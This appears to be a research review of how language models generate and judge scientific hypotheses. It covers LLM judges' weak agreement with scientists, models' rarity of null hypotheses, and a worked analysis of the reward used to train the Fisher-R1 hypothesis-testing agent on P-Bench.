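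Three models rated the same hypotheses, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any of these measures. The models' ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 on a scale from 1 to 9. A grader like this would give similar scores to sound and empty explanations.

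Asking judges which of two hypotheses was better worked more reliably than comparing their separate ratings. On the probability of being true, the judges' direct choices matched the scientists' preferences 60 to 61% of the time, compared with 43 to 55% when the researchers inferred the judges' preferences from ratings. But the direct choices changed when the researchers reworded the question in logically equivalent ways. Two human reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agreed about 61% of the time, but this is only a rough comparison because the task was different.

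The scientists' ratings are also opinions, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true. They gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own. A human grader may accept a false explanation because it matches what they expected, so it is worth testing human graders on null tables too.

The study also asked how often models propose that there is nothing to find. Bao and colleagues trained a classifier to spot null hypotheses, meaning explicit proposals of no effect, no relationship or no difference. Scientists seldom made such proposals, and every language model made them less often still, including systems that searched the web. (The abstract goes further and states that no model proposes them spontaneously, but the results describe a low rate.)

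This finding doesn't give a false-positive rate, because a model that rarely proposes a null hypothesis might still recognise noise when it analyses a table. The prompts asked for hypotheses about a scientific puzzle, which invites positive proposals, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o and o3. The researchers suggest that models rarely propose null hypotheses because they learned from a literature that seldom publishes null results. They also report that the share of papers in medicine and social science with no null claim in the abstract rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, reversing an earlier decline. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but other changes in those years could have contributed.

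### Training a model to test hypotheses

Miao and colleagues trained Fisher-R1, a hypothesis-testing agent, with a reward that includes statistical accuracy. The simulated tasks cover 27 statistical methods and samples of about 30 to 4,800 observations. Some tasks contain no effect. Because the answer key records the correct test's result, the agent learns from those tasks to behave like a sound test at the 5% level, but not to be more cautious than one.

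Training had two stages. In the first, the agent imitated 3,851 analyses written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers kept because their decisions matched the key. In the second, the agent attempted each task eight times and received a reward for each attempt:

reward = 0.9 × e^(−|z(reported p) − z(reference p)|) + 0.1 × (1 if the decisions match, otherwise 0)

Here z(p) converts p to a bell-curve value in the same way as P-Bench's Strict score, with values above 5 counted as 5. An attempt earns no points if it lacks code or a readable answer.

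Suppose the correct test gives p = 0.40 and the agent reports p = 0.04. The z-values are 0.84 and 2.05, which differ by 1.21, so the first part of the reward is 0.9 × e^(−1.21), or about 0.27. The second part is zero because the agent rejected the null hypothesis and the reference analysis did not. A false claim of a significant effect therefore still receives about 0.27 out of 1.

An agent that makes the reverse mistake, reporting 0.40 when the reference is 0.04, earns the same 0.27. The reward penalizes overstating and understating the evidence equally, so it has no counterpart to a high L. Getting the decision right also has little effect on the reward. An agent that reports 0.04 when the reference is 0.06 gets the decision wrong but still earns about 0.76.

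The reward does favour restraint on tasks with no effect. If the reference p-values on those tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that always reported 0.04 would earn about 0.30 on average, while one that always reported 0.50 would earn about 0.69. Training can also discourage a false claim that earns 0.27, because it compares each attempt with the other seven at the same task. If the others earn close to 1, the agent becomes less likely to repeat the false claim. If most of the others crash and earn nothing, training reinforces it.

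After training, the 7-billion-parameter version reached the right decision with a p-value close to the reference on 65.7% of P-Bench's easy tasks, up from 36.3%, and on 30.6% of its hard ones, up from 13.2%. Both stages contributed, since the reward stage alone reached only 44.4% and 25.2%, and imitation alone only 30.2% and 14.3%.

Much of the gain came from the trained agent completing more tasks. In one attempt at each of the 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 185 to 36, while wrong choices of method fell from 50 to 29. The trained agent also failed 30 tasks that the original model had solved. Its success rate on tasks with deliberately damaged data rose from 12% to 23%.

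P-Bench doesn't report false positives separately, so these results don't show whether training reduced them. The agent's answer form also offers only two conclusions, "reject" and "fail to reject", so it can't learn to report that the data are insufficient. An evaluator could measure how training affected false claims by running the original and trained models on the same null and signal tables and comparing how often each model answers "reject" on each kind of table.
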